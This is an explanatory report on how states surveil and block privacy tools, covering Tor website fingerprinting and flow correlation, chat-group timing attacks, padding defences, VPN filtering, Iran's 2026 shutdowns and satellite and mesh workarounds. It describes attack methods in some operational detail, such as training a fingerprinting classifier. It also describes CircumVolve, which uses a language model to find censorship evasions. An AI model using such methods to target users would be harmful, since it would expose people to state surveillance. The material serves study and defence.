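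Some messaging apps have prepared for such an attack. In September 2023 Signal began adding a post-quantum key to the exchange that starts a conversation, and in October 2025 it announced the same protection for the keys that follow. Apple's iMessage has used post-quantum keys since March 2024. WhatsApp's opening exchange still relied on X25519 alone when Gegenhuber and colleagues collected its keys in early 2025.

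In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was surprised by the NSA's haste because the post-quantum algorithms are relatively new. Signal reduces the risk of relying on new algorithms by combining post-quantum keys with conventional ones, so an attacker has to break both. A separate set of Anthropic papers, published on 30 November, described a quantum attack on the type of mathematics behind the new standards, but according to Bellovin it would take a quantum computer larger than the universe.

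New keys protect only new messages, so a conversation recorded in 2022 stays as weakly protected as it was. A new conversation has the stronger protection only if both phones run recent versions of the app. Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026), in *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*, therefore advise people to keep their software up to date. Updating is harder where the government blocks the app or the store that supplies it.

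## Can AI traffic analysis show who is using these tools?

A government can often find out who uses Tor without any AI. In December 2013 a Harvard student, Eldo Kim, sent bomb threats to the university through Tor. Harvard's network records showed that he had connected to Tor over the campus wireless network in the hours before the emails arrived, and he confessed when the FBI questioned him. Tor publishes the addresses of most of its relays, so a phone company can list the customers who connect to them. Some users disguise their connections, and states look for disguised connections mostly to block them.

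Machine learning is more useful for finding out what the people on the list are doing. Suppose Ana, the nurse who arranged a strike meeting on Signal, also uses Tor to read a banned guide to organising strikes. Her government can try to recognise the guide from the pattern of her traffic, or to match her traffic with what leaves the guide's website. It can also use the timing of messages to work out that she belongs to the strike group.

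### Recognising a page by its traffic

A browser fetches a web page in pieces, first the text and then the pictures and scripts it calls for. Tor cuts everything into cells of about 512 bytes, so they all look alike. But it doesn't change how many cells a page needs, and it barely changes the order in which they go back and forth. Website fingerprinting means recognising a page from this pattern.

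An officer who wants to catch readers of the guide first loads it through Tor a few hundred times. He records each visit as a string of plus and minus signs, with a plus for each cell his computer sent and a minus for each it received. He does the same for any other pages he cares about. He also records thousands of visits by other Tor users, whose destinations he doesn't know, as examples of everything else. Then he trains a neural network to tell the groups apart, runs it on Ana's traffic, and counts a match when the guide scores above a threshold he has chosen. He only has to watch the link between Ana and her first relay, called the guard. Her phone company, the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, or the guard's operator can do that.

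Most tests of website fingerprinting have used automated visits in a laboratory, where the attack works very well. In *Online Website Fingerprinting*, Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022) tested it on real users' traffic. They trained their system at an exit relay, the last relay in the chain, where the site a user is visiting is visible. The system was right more than 95 percent of the time when monitoring five popular sites, but less than 80 percent of the time with 25. They concluded that the attack was probably infeasible for more than a small set of sites.

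In *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (2026), Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang reply that no attacker has to train that way. Data from an exit relay shows only the name of the site, so its front page and an obscure article go into one category even though their traffic is quite different. Some sites in the 2022 test also had as few as ten training examples. Shadbeh and colleagues ran their own guard relay in Canada for more than a year before they began collecting data. Their computers in Canada, Australia and Britain loaded about a hundred chosen pages through it, hundreds of times each. For background, they recorded real Tor users' traffic through the relay, without storing the users' addresses or trying to learn what they were reading. After cleaning, they had more than 800,000 recordings.

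Deep Fingerprinting, the best attack, was trained on visits from Australia and tested on visits from Canada. It caught 92.2 percent of the visits to the chosen pages (recall), and 95.6 percent of the visits it flagged were to those pages (precision). The test had one visit to a chosen page for every ten others, a base rate of 9 percent. About 70 sample visits per page were nearly enough to reach these results. The guard can tell a user's open tabs apart, which a phone company cannot easily do, but the attack did almost as well without that advantage.

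In *Beyond a Single Perspective*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested eleven website fingerprinting attacks, including Deep Fingerprinting, on real Tor traffic. The best attack's precision was only 50.3 percent when there were equal numbers of target and other visits, and 36.3 percent when there were five other visits for each target visit. Most of the attacks also did badly when users had two to five tabs open at once.

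Both studies include Deep Fingerprinting, so the gap between their results probably comes from the tests. Deng and colleagues' real traffic came from exit relays and included only about 100 visits to each monitored site, so their test may have the same handicap as the 2022 one. Shadbeh and colleagues' study is probably the better guide to what a determined government could do, because a government would choose whichever training method worked best. But their test made the attack easier in one respect, because the target visits came from an automated browser that loaded one page and waited, while Ana may have the radio playing in another tab or give up on the page halfway.

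The officer's training data also becomes outdated as websites change. When Shadbeh and colleagues tested Deep Fingerprinting on visits recorded six months after its training data, its recall fell from 95 to 58 percent. In *Enhancing Website Fingerprinting Attacks against Traffic Drift*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues largely remove this obstacle with Proteus, a system that keeps adapting to the unlabelled traffic it monitors. After 270 days, it scored 82 percent on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while eight older attacks scored below 60. Software can now do much of the steady work that specialists used to do to keep a fingerprinting system current.

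Cherubin, who led the 2022 study, still thinks fingerprinting may succeed only against a limited number of people or pages (*Conformal Prediction for Offensive Security*, 2026). That is some comfort to Tor users as a whole, but less to Ana, because a government looking for readers of one strike guide among a few hundred hospital workers is targeting few people and a single page. Cherubin also suggests a method that gives the attacker a short list of possible pages instead of a single guess, and usually an empty list when the person is reading something else. The police could then check each possibility in other ways.

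### Matching traffic at both ends of Tor

For fingerprinting, the officer has to decide in advance which pages to look for. Flow correlation works even on pages he has never seen, because it matches the traffic that enters Tor with the traffic that leaves it. Suppose the guide's website sends a short burst of data, pauses for two seconds and then sends a much longer burst, and Ana's phone receives the same pattern slightly later. If no other Tor user's traffic looks like that at that moment, she is probably the reader.

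The officer therefore has to watch both ends. An autocracy usually controls the user's end for everyone in the country, but it sees the website's end only for sites hosted at home, unless it runs exit relays or has help from abroad. Without either, it could match Ana's visit to a newspaper in the capital but not to a server in Amsterdam. Democracies have used timing this way too. The broadcaster NDR reported in 2024 that German police investigating a child-abuse forum had monitored Tor relays for months and used timing to find the relay a suspect used to enter the network. They then had the phone company Telefónica identify which of its customers were connecting to that relay.

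Correlation used to be slow because the software compared every entering flow with every leaving one, so doubling both numbers quadrupled the work. *RECTor* (Wu, Divakaran and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that avoids most of these comparisons. It splits the recording of each flow into ten five-second windows and learns which windows are distinctive, so it can cope when some of the traffic is missing. It then turns each recording into a point in an abstract space, where two recordings of the same visit should lie close together. It sorts the points into clusters and compares each recording only with those in the nearest clusters. With 500 flows at each end, a tenth of which had a match, it finished in 0.006 seconds, compared with almost 27 seconds for an attack from 2018.

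The gain in accuracy is less impressive. In the same test, RECTor found 70 percent of the true pairs, but only at a setting where it also linked 20 percent of the unrelated ones. If that error rate applies to every pair, an officer who checked one user against 499 unrelated flows would get about 100 false leads. Older attacks did worse, by up to 60 percent according to the paper's abstract and up to 40 percent according to its conclusion. The test also gave the attacker a view of both ends of the connection and used the same 100 popular websites for training and testing. Wu and colleagues say that matching traffic from unfamiliar sites remains an open problem. RECTor makes it practical to search far more traffic, but its matches are too unreliable to identify anyone without other evidence.

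### Finding the members of a chat group

In 2020 Alireza Bahramali, Amir Houmansadr and colleagues showed that someone who can see only encrypted traffic can identify the administrators and members of groups on messaging apps such as Telegram, Signal and WhatsApp. An officer records the time and size of each message in a group, either by joining it if it is public or by using an informer if it is private. He then searches the phone company's records for customers whose phones received a burst of data of about the right size a moment later. The phone of the person who posted the message will have sent a similar burst just before.

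A few messages can be enough to identify a member of a group chat. If an ordinary phone has a one in twenty chance of receiving a suitable burst in any given few seconds, the chance that it does so after five messages in a row is one in 3.2 million. If the officer has no one inside the group, he can compare phones with one another. Eight phones at a hospital that keep receiving bursts at the same moments are probably in the same chat, though he would not know what it is about. Either way, he has to watch the connections of everyone who might be a member, which is easy for a state that owns the phone company.

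Bahramali and colleagues found that the attack was less accurate against cover traffic, dummy data that a phone sends and receives to hide the real messages. They released free software that adds it without the app company's help. Later researchers took their timing data from delivery receipts instead. Others have applied traffic analysis to AI chatbots, which usually send their answers a fragment at a time. The size of each encrypted fragment roughly matches the length of its text, and Cherubin cites research showing that the sequence of sizes can reveal the topic. If Ana asks a chatbot whether nurses may legally strike, her phone company may be able to guess the subject from those sizes.

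### How often a flag is wrong

These attacks all produce flags, and a flag's value depends on how rare the behaviour is. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of target visits the system catches. Let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of innocent visits it flags, and let r be the number of innocent visits for each target visit. Then

precision = TPR / (TPR + r × FPR).

Shadbeh and colleagues reported a true positive rate of 0.922, and a precision of 0.956 when r, the ratio of negatives to positives, was 10. The false positive rate must therefore have been about 0.4 percent.

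Suppose people in Ana's city load 10,010 pages through Tor in a day, and ten of those visits are to the strike guide, so r is 1,000. The system catches nine of the ten but also flags about 42 visits to other pages, so only about 18 percent of its flags are right. Shadbeh and colleagues also count it as an error when the system matches a visit to the wrong target page. Excluding those errors lowers the FPR to about 0.34 percent and raises the precision to about 21 percent, which makes little practical difference.

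The officer can reduce false alarms by raising his threshold. At an FPR of 0.05 percent, Deep Fingerprinting still identified at least three quarters of the visits to more than 71 percent of the pages. If the guide is one of those pages, at least 60 percent of his flags would be right. Recording more background traffic also helps. When Shadbeh and colleagues increased it from 2,000 to 20,000 examples, the FPR fell from about 0.8 to 0.2 percent at a recall of 90 percent. A national phone company could collect 20,000 examples within hours.

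He can also wait for a second visit. If errors are independent, the system would wrongly flag two particular visits by the same innocent person about 0.4 percent of 0.4 percent of the time, or about one time in 55,000. It would flag a real reader both times in 85 percent of cases. At r = 1,000, requiring two flags raises the precision from 18 to 98 percent.

| Innocent visits per target visit | One flag | Two flags, independent errors | Two flags, if one false flag in ten repeats |
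|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 100 | 68% | over 99% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 98% | 67% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 83% | 17% |

Errors are seldom independent, though, because whatever caused the first one is usually still there. If a recipe site loads in the same pattern as the strike guide, someone who uses it every evening will be flagged every evening, and the officer will learn no more from the tenth flag than from the first. A slow connection can also cause repeated errors. Two newer attacks that rely on timing almost completely failed when Shadbeh and colleagues trained them in Australia and tested them in Canada, where the delay to the guard was shorter. If every false flag repeated, precision would still be below 20 percent after a second flag. Evidence of a different kind, such as an informer's report, is less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

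The officer also has to choose the two visits in advance, because anyone who uses Tor heavily will look suspicious sooner or later. Someone who loads 1,000 innocent pages over Tor in a year will collect about four false flags, and has roughly a nine in ten chance of at least two. But if Ana reads the guide every week, she will collect about 48 flags, which would stand out if errors were scattered at random. So the low base rate protects a one-time reader much better than a regular one. It also protects people who watch videos, because there are so many videos. Walsh, Barton and Kölsch (2025), in *Improved Open-World Fingerprinting Increases Threat to Streaming Video Privacy*, cut false positives by up to 92 percent when catching half of the target videos. They still expected precision to be a problem on platforms with hundreds of millions of videos.

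A regime may not care much about precision. No fair court would convict someone on an 18 percent chance, but a police chief can treat about 50 flags as a list of people whose phones are worth searching. If the searches find nine readers, he may consider the week's work worthwhile, and the innocent people on the list suffer most of the harm from his mistakes. Russian police were already detaining people before holidays who had no protest planned, so false positives evidently did not deter the police.

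This has a limit, because people have less reason to obey if obeying doesn't keep them safe. But an innocent person can avoid these flags by not using Tor, so the flags will probably frighten cautious people away from it, which helps the police. If nine in ten innocent visits disappeared and the strikers kept reading, r would fall from 1,000 to 100, and the precision of a single flag would rise from 18 to 68 percent.

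### What hiding costs

Padding adds dummy data so that different pages look more alike. In *Website fingerprinting on Nym*, Jollès, Wicky and colleagues (2026) measured how much time and data several kinds of padding use and how well they work. In their tests, an attacker tried to identify which website was visited, knowing it was one of 58, so a random guess would be right less than 2 percent of the time. They simulated most of the defences on recorded traffic. In the results below, an unprotected page load takes 1 unit of time and 1 unit of data.

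| Protection | Loading time | Data used | Attack's F1 score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tor | 3.8 | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| Tor with fake bursts (WTF-PAD) | 3.8 | 2.3 | 0.86 |
| Tor with random padding at the start (FRONT) | 3.8 | 2.8 | 0.65 |
| Tor at a constant rate (Tamaraw) | 12.7 | 3.7 | 0.06 |
| Nym, live network | 13.4 | 9.9 | 0.71 |
| Nym, test network | 4.8 | 4.5 | 0.87 |
| Nym with fake bursts (WTF4Nym) | 4.8 | 5.2 | 0.39 |
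| Nym with steady traffic both ways (POISS-OFF) | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.06 |

Tamaraw works by sending packets at fixed intervals, even when there is nothing to send, so nearly every page looks the same. A page that would load in two seconds without protection takes about 25. Volunteers pay for Tor's relays, so the extra data burdens the network as well as its users. Pulls, Korhonen and colleagues (2026) say in *Ephemeral Network-Layer Fingerprinting Defenses* that the delay and extra data make defences hard to deploy widely, and they propose padding with adjustable overhead.

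Splitting traffic adds less overhead. Recent versions of Tor can send one page over two routes with different guards, mainly to avoid congestion. Shadbeh and colleagues found that this cut the F1 score of the Deep Fingerprinting attack from 0.94 to 0.38 when the attacker ran one of the guards. But Tor prefers the faster route, so an attacker can undo much of this protection by running a fast relay. When Shadbeh and colleagues delayed traffic to all guards except the attacker's by 128 milliseconds, another attack caught 88 percent of visits, up from 52. Splitting doesn't protect against Ana's phone company, because it carries both routes.

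*MUFFLER* (Seo, You and colleagues, 2025) applies splitting to flow correlation. It spreads and shuffles users' connections between the exit relay and the website, so the traffic there no longer resembles the traffic at the user's end. Attackers who accepted 1 percent of false pairs could then find only 1 percent of true pairs, which is no better than guessing. MUFFLER used only 2.17 percent more data, compared with roughly 250 percent for older padding tools that Seo and colleagues measured. The drawback is that both the exit relay and the website have to install it, which a group that publishes a strike guide might do but a state newspaper would not.

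Mix networks do more than Tor to hide timing. In Nym, each packet takes its own random route through three layers of computers, called mix nodes. Each node holds the packet for a random time, 50 milliseconds on average by default, so that packets leave in a different order than they arrived. The user's device also sends dummy packets, so an observer cannot easily tell when it is sending real ones.

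This design suits short messages better than web pages. By default, Nym's dummy packets hide what the user sends, but the web page comes back without any, in bursts that are easy to recognise. Delays can also help the attacker. With the dummy packets turned off, Jollès and colleagues raised the average delay at each node from zero to 100 milliseconds, and the attack's F1 score rose from 0.91 to 0.98 because the longer wait separated the user's requests from the replies and made the pattern clearer. Nym's live network resisted the attack better than the test network, partly because its packets often arrived late and out of order, which also made it very slow.

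Two new defences add dummy traffic on the way back to the user. WTF4Nym inserts fake bursts that look like real ones, and POISS-OFF keeps up a steady stream while the page loads. WTF4Nym also weakens flow correlation, reducing the chance that an attack ranks a true pair above a false one from 96.5 to 72.2 percent, where guessing would score 50 percent. But WTF4Nym doesn't help if the attacker runs the gateway through which the user enters Nym, because that gateway creates the fake bursts.

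Nym may suit Ana's messages to her strike group better than it suits her reading. A phone that sends and receives dummy packets all day could hide a few short messages among them, and Jollès and colleagues mention Signal messages as an example. But Ana would pay for that data even on days when she sent nothing, and her phone company could still see that she used Nym, which is far less common than Tor. *Analysis and Attacks on the Reputation System of Nym* (Cao and Green, 2026) found that an attacker with moderate resources may be able to take over some of the active mix nodes by manipulating the scores Nym uses to choose them.

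## Can a state block the tools or switch off the network?

A government that can see someone connecting to Tor can cut the connection without knowing what they read. It needs less certainty to block a connection than to arrest someone, since most mistaken blocks only stop a page from loading. But some of those pages belong to banks and suppliers, and harsher blocking methods disrupt more ordinary business, so even a government that can block almost anything has to decide how much disruption to accept.

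### Blocking addresses and recognising protocols

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden sites and addresses. When someone in Iran looks up a banned site, the network sends back a false address that leads to a blocking notice, as Aceto, Persico and Pescapè (2026) describe in *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*. This stops people who don't use a circumvention tool, but it works less well against the tools, which can change address. Tor's Snowflake system, for example, sends traffic through the web browsers of volunteers abroad, who come and go too quickly for a censor to list them all.

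When a state blocks the internet addresses a tool uses, it also blocks any other services that share them. In April 2018 Russia tried to block Telegram, which moved its traffic to Amazon's and Google's cloud servers. The regulator, Roskomnadzor, then blocked more than 15 million of those companies' addresses. This broke online shops and games, but Telegram kept working, and Russia lifted the ban in 2020. Some tools deliberately used cloud companies to hide where their traffic was going. ChinaFile's *Blocking Circumvention Technologies* describes how a user in China could send data to an Amazon server, which opened it, found that its real destination was Signal and passed it on. A government could stop this only by blocking Amazon. The protection depended on the companies allowing it, and Google and Amazon ended the practice on their own servers in 2018.

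Censors can avoid some of this damage with deep packet inspection, which reads the data inside each packet crossing the phone company's network as well as the address on it. A secure connection usually begins with a message that reveals the website's name, and many VPNs open a connection in a recognisable way. Filters that detect these openings block most ordinary VPNs, including private ones whose addresses aren't on any blocklist.

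Developers responded with protocols that encrypt every byte, so that the whole connection looks like random data. In November 2021 China began blocking those as well, using a crude rule that lets through anything resembling familiar traffic and stops the rest. Researchers who measured the rule estimated that it would also block about 0.6 percent of normal connections. Apparently to limit this, the authorities applied the rule to only about a quarter of connections and only to certain foreign data centres.

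Other governments can buy similar equipment. On 11 September 2025 hackers published more than 500 gigabytes of files from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, and from a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Geedge's chief scientist, Fang Binxing, helped design the Great Firewall, China's national internet filter. According to Mingshi Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak*, the files show that the company serves governments in Xinjiang, Jiangsu and Fujian and also sells abroad. InterSecLab, a research group that studied the leak, found contracts with Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and one country it could not identify.

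Geedge's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, is installed inside phone companies and can scan, filter or block almost all of a country's traffic. The Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* describes companion software that lets security agencies search for VPN users and write new blocking rules from the results. A government that buys the system to block VPNs also gets a way to list the people who use them. The buyers seem to get much the same technology that China uses at home. Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026) analysed the leaked code in *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* and found that the gateway is one of the Great Firewall's three known filtering systems, according to Risky Business' *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall*.

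Western sanctions did not keep this technology out of Pakistan. The Canadian company Sandvine ended its contract there in 2023 under American pressure, and Geedge took over, building on the hardware Sandvine left behind, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). In August 2024 Pakistan's software trade association warned that slow connections, which it blamed on the new filter, could cost the industry $300 million. Geedge also began work in Myanmar in 2023. Lantern (2025), which makes a circumvention tool, cites measurements showing that people there could barely use Psiphon, a rival tool, from June 2024 to March 2025. The timing fits Geedge's arrival, though the army had other ways to block Psiphon.

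### Russia's machine-learning filter

Roskomnadzor has spent 2.27 billion roubles on a machine-learning filter and put it into service. Antipov (2026) reports this in *Нейросеть решила, что вы используете VPN* ("The neural network has decided you are using a VPN"), citing the regulator's digital programme for 2026. The regulator has not named the developer or explained the method, beyond saying that the system is not a large language model.

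An older filter needs a known address or a known opening to match. A trained model could estimate how likely a connection is to be a VPN from the sizes of its packets, the gaps between them, its length and the balance of data going in and out. It might then catch a private VPN that had just changed its address and disguise. Checking every packet this way would take a lot of computing and could slow the whole network. Antipov describes a design that needs less computing, in which the model finds new patterns offline and the filtering boxes already installed at phone companies apply them as ordinary rules. The boxes still seem to matter more than the model, since the same programme sets aside about 10.2 billion roubles to install and upgrade them, more than four times the cost of the machine learning.

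A draft of Russia's national AI roadmap included a system that could block 95 percent of VPNs. That plan had been removed from the roadmap by October 2026, as Amir (2026) reported in *Russia drafted plans for AI that could block 95% of VPNs*. The filter has separate funding, so the government may have dropped the target and kept the project. Blocking 95 out of 100 VPN services would stop far fewer than 95 percent of users if most of them switched to the other five, but those five would then be crowded and well known, and the censors would target them next.

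Roskomnadzor has published no tests, so nobody outside it knows how accurate the filter is. But detecting VPNs is easier than finding the readers of one strike guide, because VPNs are common. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 connections use a VPN, and the filter blocks 95 of those and about four (0.4 percent) of the other 900. About 96 percent of the blocked connections would then be VPNs.

Blocking VPN traffic would also cut off many VPNs that the government wants to keep. Companies use the same software to let staff reach office systems from home, and Antipov names this as the main risk for business. A better detection model wouldn't solve this, because a bank's VPN and a dissident's can produce identical traffic. The government could exempt companies that register their VPNs, but it would then be approving connections one by one.

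### Language models looking for a way past

AI can also help people get round filters. Until recently, researchers did most of this work by hand, studying each new kind of blocking, guessing what triggered it and testing changes, which often took weeks or months. In November 2026 a group that included Ali Zohaib, Jade Sheffey and Amir Houmansadr published CircumVolve, which uses a language model to do much of the guessing. UMass Amherst's *Researchers Use AI to Outsmart Nation-State Internet Censorship* (2026) introduces the project, and the anoni.net community's *CircumVolve, a study using large language models to search for censorship evasion* (2026) gives the details.

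CircumVolve starts with a short program that changes how a connection is written. The model rewrites the program many times, and the system keeps the best versions for another round. A version scores well only if it gets past the censor and the website still answers properly, so the model can't succeed by leaving out the name of the banned site. The researchers first tested versions against software that imitates a censor, which let them see why a version worked. They then tried them on real networks in China, Iran, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, using servers they rented there.

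They found 47 ways past the filters, 27 of which they believed nobody had documented before. At least one worked for every protocol they tested in each country, though a method that worked in one country often failed in another. In successful runs, the median cost of using the model before the first success was under a dollar. That figure excludes failed runs and the time experts spent designing the tests.

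The tests covered only filters that apply rules to standard protocols, and did not include connections that look like random data, which many circumvention tools use. A rented server in a data centre may also face different filtering from a phone on a mobile network. The researchers used a single model, GPT-5.1, and finished their work in Iran before the shutdown that began on 28 February 2026. Ordinary users won't benefit until developers build the methods into apps that reach their phones.

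The researchers published their code, knowing that censors could use it to close the gaps. They argue that wealthy censors could find the same methods anyway and often take months to change their equipment. They also think evaders have the advantage, because a filter must interpret every protocol perfectly, while an evader needs to find only one mistake. This is a good argument against filters that block only the traffic they recognise, but it fails against whitelisting, which blocks everything the state has not approved. Evaders then have to disguise their traffic as an approved service or send it through one.

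### App stores and national messengers

A government can also press companies to remove tools from their app stores. Apple removed VPN apps from its Chinese store in 2017 and from its Russian store in 2024, and in April 2024 it removed WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram in China at the government's request. During the 2019 Hong Kong protests, it withdrew an app that showed where police were. This is easy for a government, because the company does the work and takes most of the blame. Removal mainly affects iPhone users, since people with Android phones can usually install an app from a file. It also cuts off updates for people who already have the app, including fixes for newly found weaknesses in its encryption.

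Russia has gone further by promoting its own messenger. Since September 2025, phones sold there have had to come with Max, an app made by the social network VK. Max doesn't offer end-to-end encryption. Roskomnadzor restricted voice calls on WhatsApp and Telegram in August 2025, and in February 2026 it blocked WhatsApp and slowed Telegram.

A national messenger draws people in by moving their friends onto it. Ana can keep Signal, but if her patients and the parents at her daughter's school use Max, she will need Max too, and having both will make her look more unusual. Antipov's article on the filter carries a publisher's notice that reads, in translation, "We're on MAX. Sorry." The annoyance is hard to measure, but it reaches people the government needs. When Telegram slowed down, pro-war bloggers complained that soldiers at the front depended on it.

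### Iran, from filtering to a blackout

Whitelisting requires useful domestic services, or the country can't function once the filter is on. Russia has been preparing for this. When authorities cut mobile internet in the regions, usually citing drone attacks, they try to keep approved services running, including Max, the government's website and the big online shops. Iran spent more than a decade building its domestic system, the National Information Network, and in 2026 it used both whitelisting and full shutdowns.

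| Period | What the authorities did | What people could still use |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 to 7 January 2026 | Cut or slowed connections in parts of Tehran and other cities where people were protesting | Most networks elsewhere, with unreliable VPNs |
| 8 January | Stopped almost all international traffic by 22:15 local time | Almost nothing |
| 9 to 14 January | Kept the country offline, with texts and most phone calls cut as well | Starlink satellite links, a few proxies, some landline calls |
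| 15 to 26 January | Restored texts, then domestic apps, then Google Search | Approved services, on an erratic connection |
| 27 January to 27 February | Let through approved services only | Gmail, maps, app stores and ChatGPT, with some other sites through VPNs |
| 28 February to 26 May | Cut the country off again during the war with the United States and Israel | Mainly domestic services |
| Since 26 May | Reopened international links and kept heavy filtering | A slower connection, with major social networks hard to reach |

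The government could do this quickly because nearly all Iran's international traffic passes through one state company. During the shutdown, the company's equipment discarded the traffic while most Iranian networks kept announcing their addresses to the world. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026) found in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* that 80 to 88 percent of addresses stayed visible in the shutdowns of 2022 and 2026, compared with as little as 55 percent in 2019. Keeping the addresses visible makes it easy to let selected traffic through again.

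Network responses from inside Iran are hard to interpret. In January about 3 percent of the networks that normally answer test signals from abroad still did so. Filterwatch, which monitors Iranian internet controls for the Miaan Group, a human-rights organisation, thinks these probably belonged to government bodies and others with approved access. Aceto and colleagues say some may have been measurement errors. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found support for both explanations in the second shutdown. The surviving networks behind the state gateway were mostly the gateway's own equipment, the state backbone and the core of the mobile network, while several other apparent survivors connected through foreign companies and had never passed through the gateway. After each reopening, scans from abroad counted about 3.6 times as many Iranian devices as before, but most of these did not exist, because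 a device at the gateway was sending false replies.

The blackout hindered protest roughly as the threshold model predicts. A crowd in Isfahan could not easily learn how big the crowd in Shiraz was, and the security forces held together. The state also lost some of its own surveillance, because phone companies could not map who was messaging whom while messaging was down.

The shutdown cost the economy about 5 trillion tomans a day, according to an estimate that Filterwatch cites, or roughly $35 million at that month's street exchange rate. Some 10 million people earned their living through online business. Filterwatch thinks the losses, together with unrest and foreign pressure, pushed the government to start reopening in mid-January. That is plausible, but the government later kept the country offline for 86 days. At 5 trillion tomans a day, this would have cost about 430 trillion, though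 the war was disrupting business anyway. A ruler who feels threatened enough can evidently accept such losses for months, partly because they fall mostly on other people.

Whitelisting made the shutdown less damaging to the government by restoring access to the people whose losses hurt it most. Aceto and colleagues describe a trial at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce, where merchants got international access after proving their identity in person, registering a fixed IP address and signing a pledge not to misuse it. University professors and some businesses also got better connections. Officials and loyalists had "white" SIM cards without the usual filters. The authorities cut even these at first, but state news agencies kept posting on Telegram and X throughout. A channel linked to Hassan Khomeini, a grandson of the Islamic Republic's founder, came back on 13 January, the same day he condemned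 the protests. This resembles the bargaining models, in which people with something to withhold get concessions that others don't. Here, the government also records who receives the concession and can take it away.

For everyone else, reopening did not restore the access they had before the shutdown. Traffic was at about a quarter of its earlier level when the connection first came back and at 58.9 percent on 12 February. The share of Iranians back online may have been higher than that, because video uses far more data than messages and YouTube had hardly returned, while the use of Gmail and Google Maps was close to normal. Tests showed that WhatsApp, which most Iranians could reach before the shutdown, was blocked.

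### Did Iran's own network stay up?

Filterwatch says that the authorities shut down the domestic network on 8 January, along with text messaging and landlines, but it also says a messaging app supported hundreds of thousands of users over domestic infrastructure that "stayed operational under the blackout". Aceto and colleagues say the authorities cut the domestic network in the first phase.

The 3 percent figure can't settle this, because it counts replies to signals from abroad, and a shop in Tehran could have been exchanging data with its bank without answering any of them. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka's probes have the same limit. Still, the order of events is fairly clear. The authorities cut domestic services at the start, text messaging returned on 15 and 16 January, and by 17 January domestic platforms were running again, at first mainly for accounts the government had verified.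 Most of the app's users may have joined after that, while the rest of the internet was still down. It's also possible that parts of the domestic network never failed. Measurements from inside Iran between 9 and 14 January might show which, but none of these studies includes them.

During a shutdown, a tool that runs over the domestic network can serve a great many people as long as the state needs that network for banking and taxis. It fails in the most severe shutdowns, when the state switches off its own services too.

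Volunteers, whom Filterwatch calls helpers, kept these tools running. In a survey by ASL19 and Gazzetta that Filterwatch cites, 76 percent of respondents said they had helped someone else get connected during the shutdown of June 2025. Helpers set up servers, installed apps for relatives and shared proxy settings, sometimes in the comments under articles on state-approved news sites. "One of my friends set up a server, and I'm using that," one user reported. Nobody could say whether the proxies were safe, because whoever runs a server can read anything its users send without encryption, and the police could run one under a friendly name.

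When Iranians regained internet access on 26 May, the service was worse than before they lost it. Habinibia (2026), in *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks*, reported in June that connections were slower and that Instagram and TikTok were very hard to reach even with a VPN. RFE/RL's *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet With New Bill* reports that lawmakers have since received a bill to tighten censorship and limit access, which critics compare to one that parliament abandoned. Radio Farda's *فریدام هاوس* (2026) reported that the American organisation Freedom House cut Iran's internet freedom score from 13 to 9 out of 100, level with the most repressive countries. On 1 December Novak (2026), in *Iran's Internet*, wrote that access was becoming more expensive and that black-market VPN sellers were profiting from the censorship. Novak's outlet opposes the government, but the rest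 of the evidence is consistent with this account.

### Satellites and Bluetooth

A satellite link avoids the state gateway. A Starlink terminal, a flat dish about the size of a large pizza box, exchanges signals with satellites that pass the traffic to ground stations in other countries. Iranians had smuggled in perhaps 50,000 terminals by January 2026, about one for every 1,800 people. Filterwatch says the terminals gave thousands of people a connection during the blackout. A household could share its link with neighbours, and anyone connected could send out video that others had filmed.

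Iran responded with jamming. Satellite terminals normally use GPS to find their position, so jamming GPS disrupts them, and a jammer can also target the satellite signal itself. Amir Rashidi of the Miaan Group told journalists that users were losing about 30 percent of their data at first and more than 80 percent in some places within hours. The effects varied by district because a jammer covers a limited area. GPS jamming also disrupts navigation for everyone nearby. Iran had made owning a terminal a crime in 2025, and police can look for dishes on roofs or track their radio signals. Satellite links therefore work well for getting news out of a country but poorly for keeping its population in touch.

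Bluetooth mesh apps work without internet or mobile service, because each phone passes messages to others nearby, which pass them on. Bluetooth reaches perhaps 30 metres in a city, and messages can hop across a whole area only if each phone has, on average, about four and a half others in range. At 30 metres, that takes about 1,600 people per square kilometre running the app, or 13 percent of the population in a city as dense as Tehran. If walls halve the range, it takes more than half the population.

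A mesh network is much easier to form in a packed square. With one person per square metre, it would be enough for about one in 600 to run the app. But Bitchat, a mesh app that the Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey released in July 2025, stops passing a message on after seven hops, or roughly 200 metres. Somebody has to carry news between districts on foot with a phone, much as couriers carried samizdat.

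Few people install such an app before they need it, and a shutdown makes it hard to download. During Nepal's protests in September 2025, Bitchat had nearly 49,000 downloads there in one day, according to one of its developers. Even if everyone who downloaded it had been in the city of Kathmandu, which covers about 50 square kilometres, there would have been fewer than 1,000 users per square kilometre. The app could have helped inside a crowd, but it could not have replaced the phone network.

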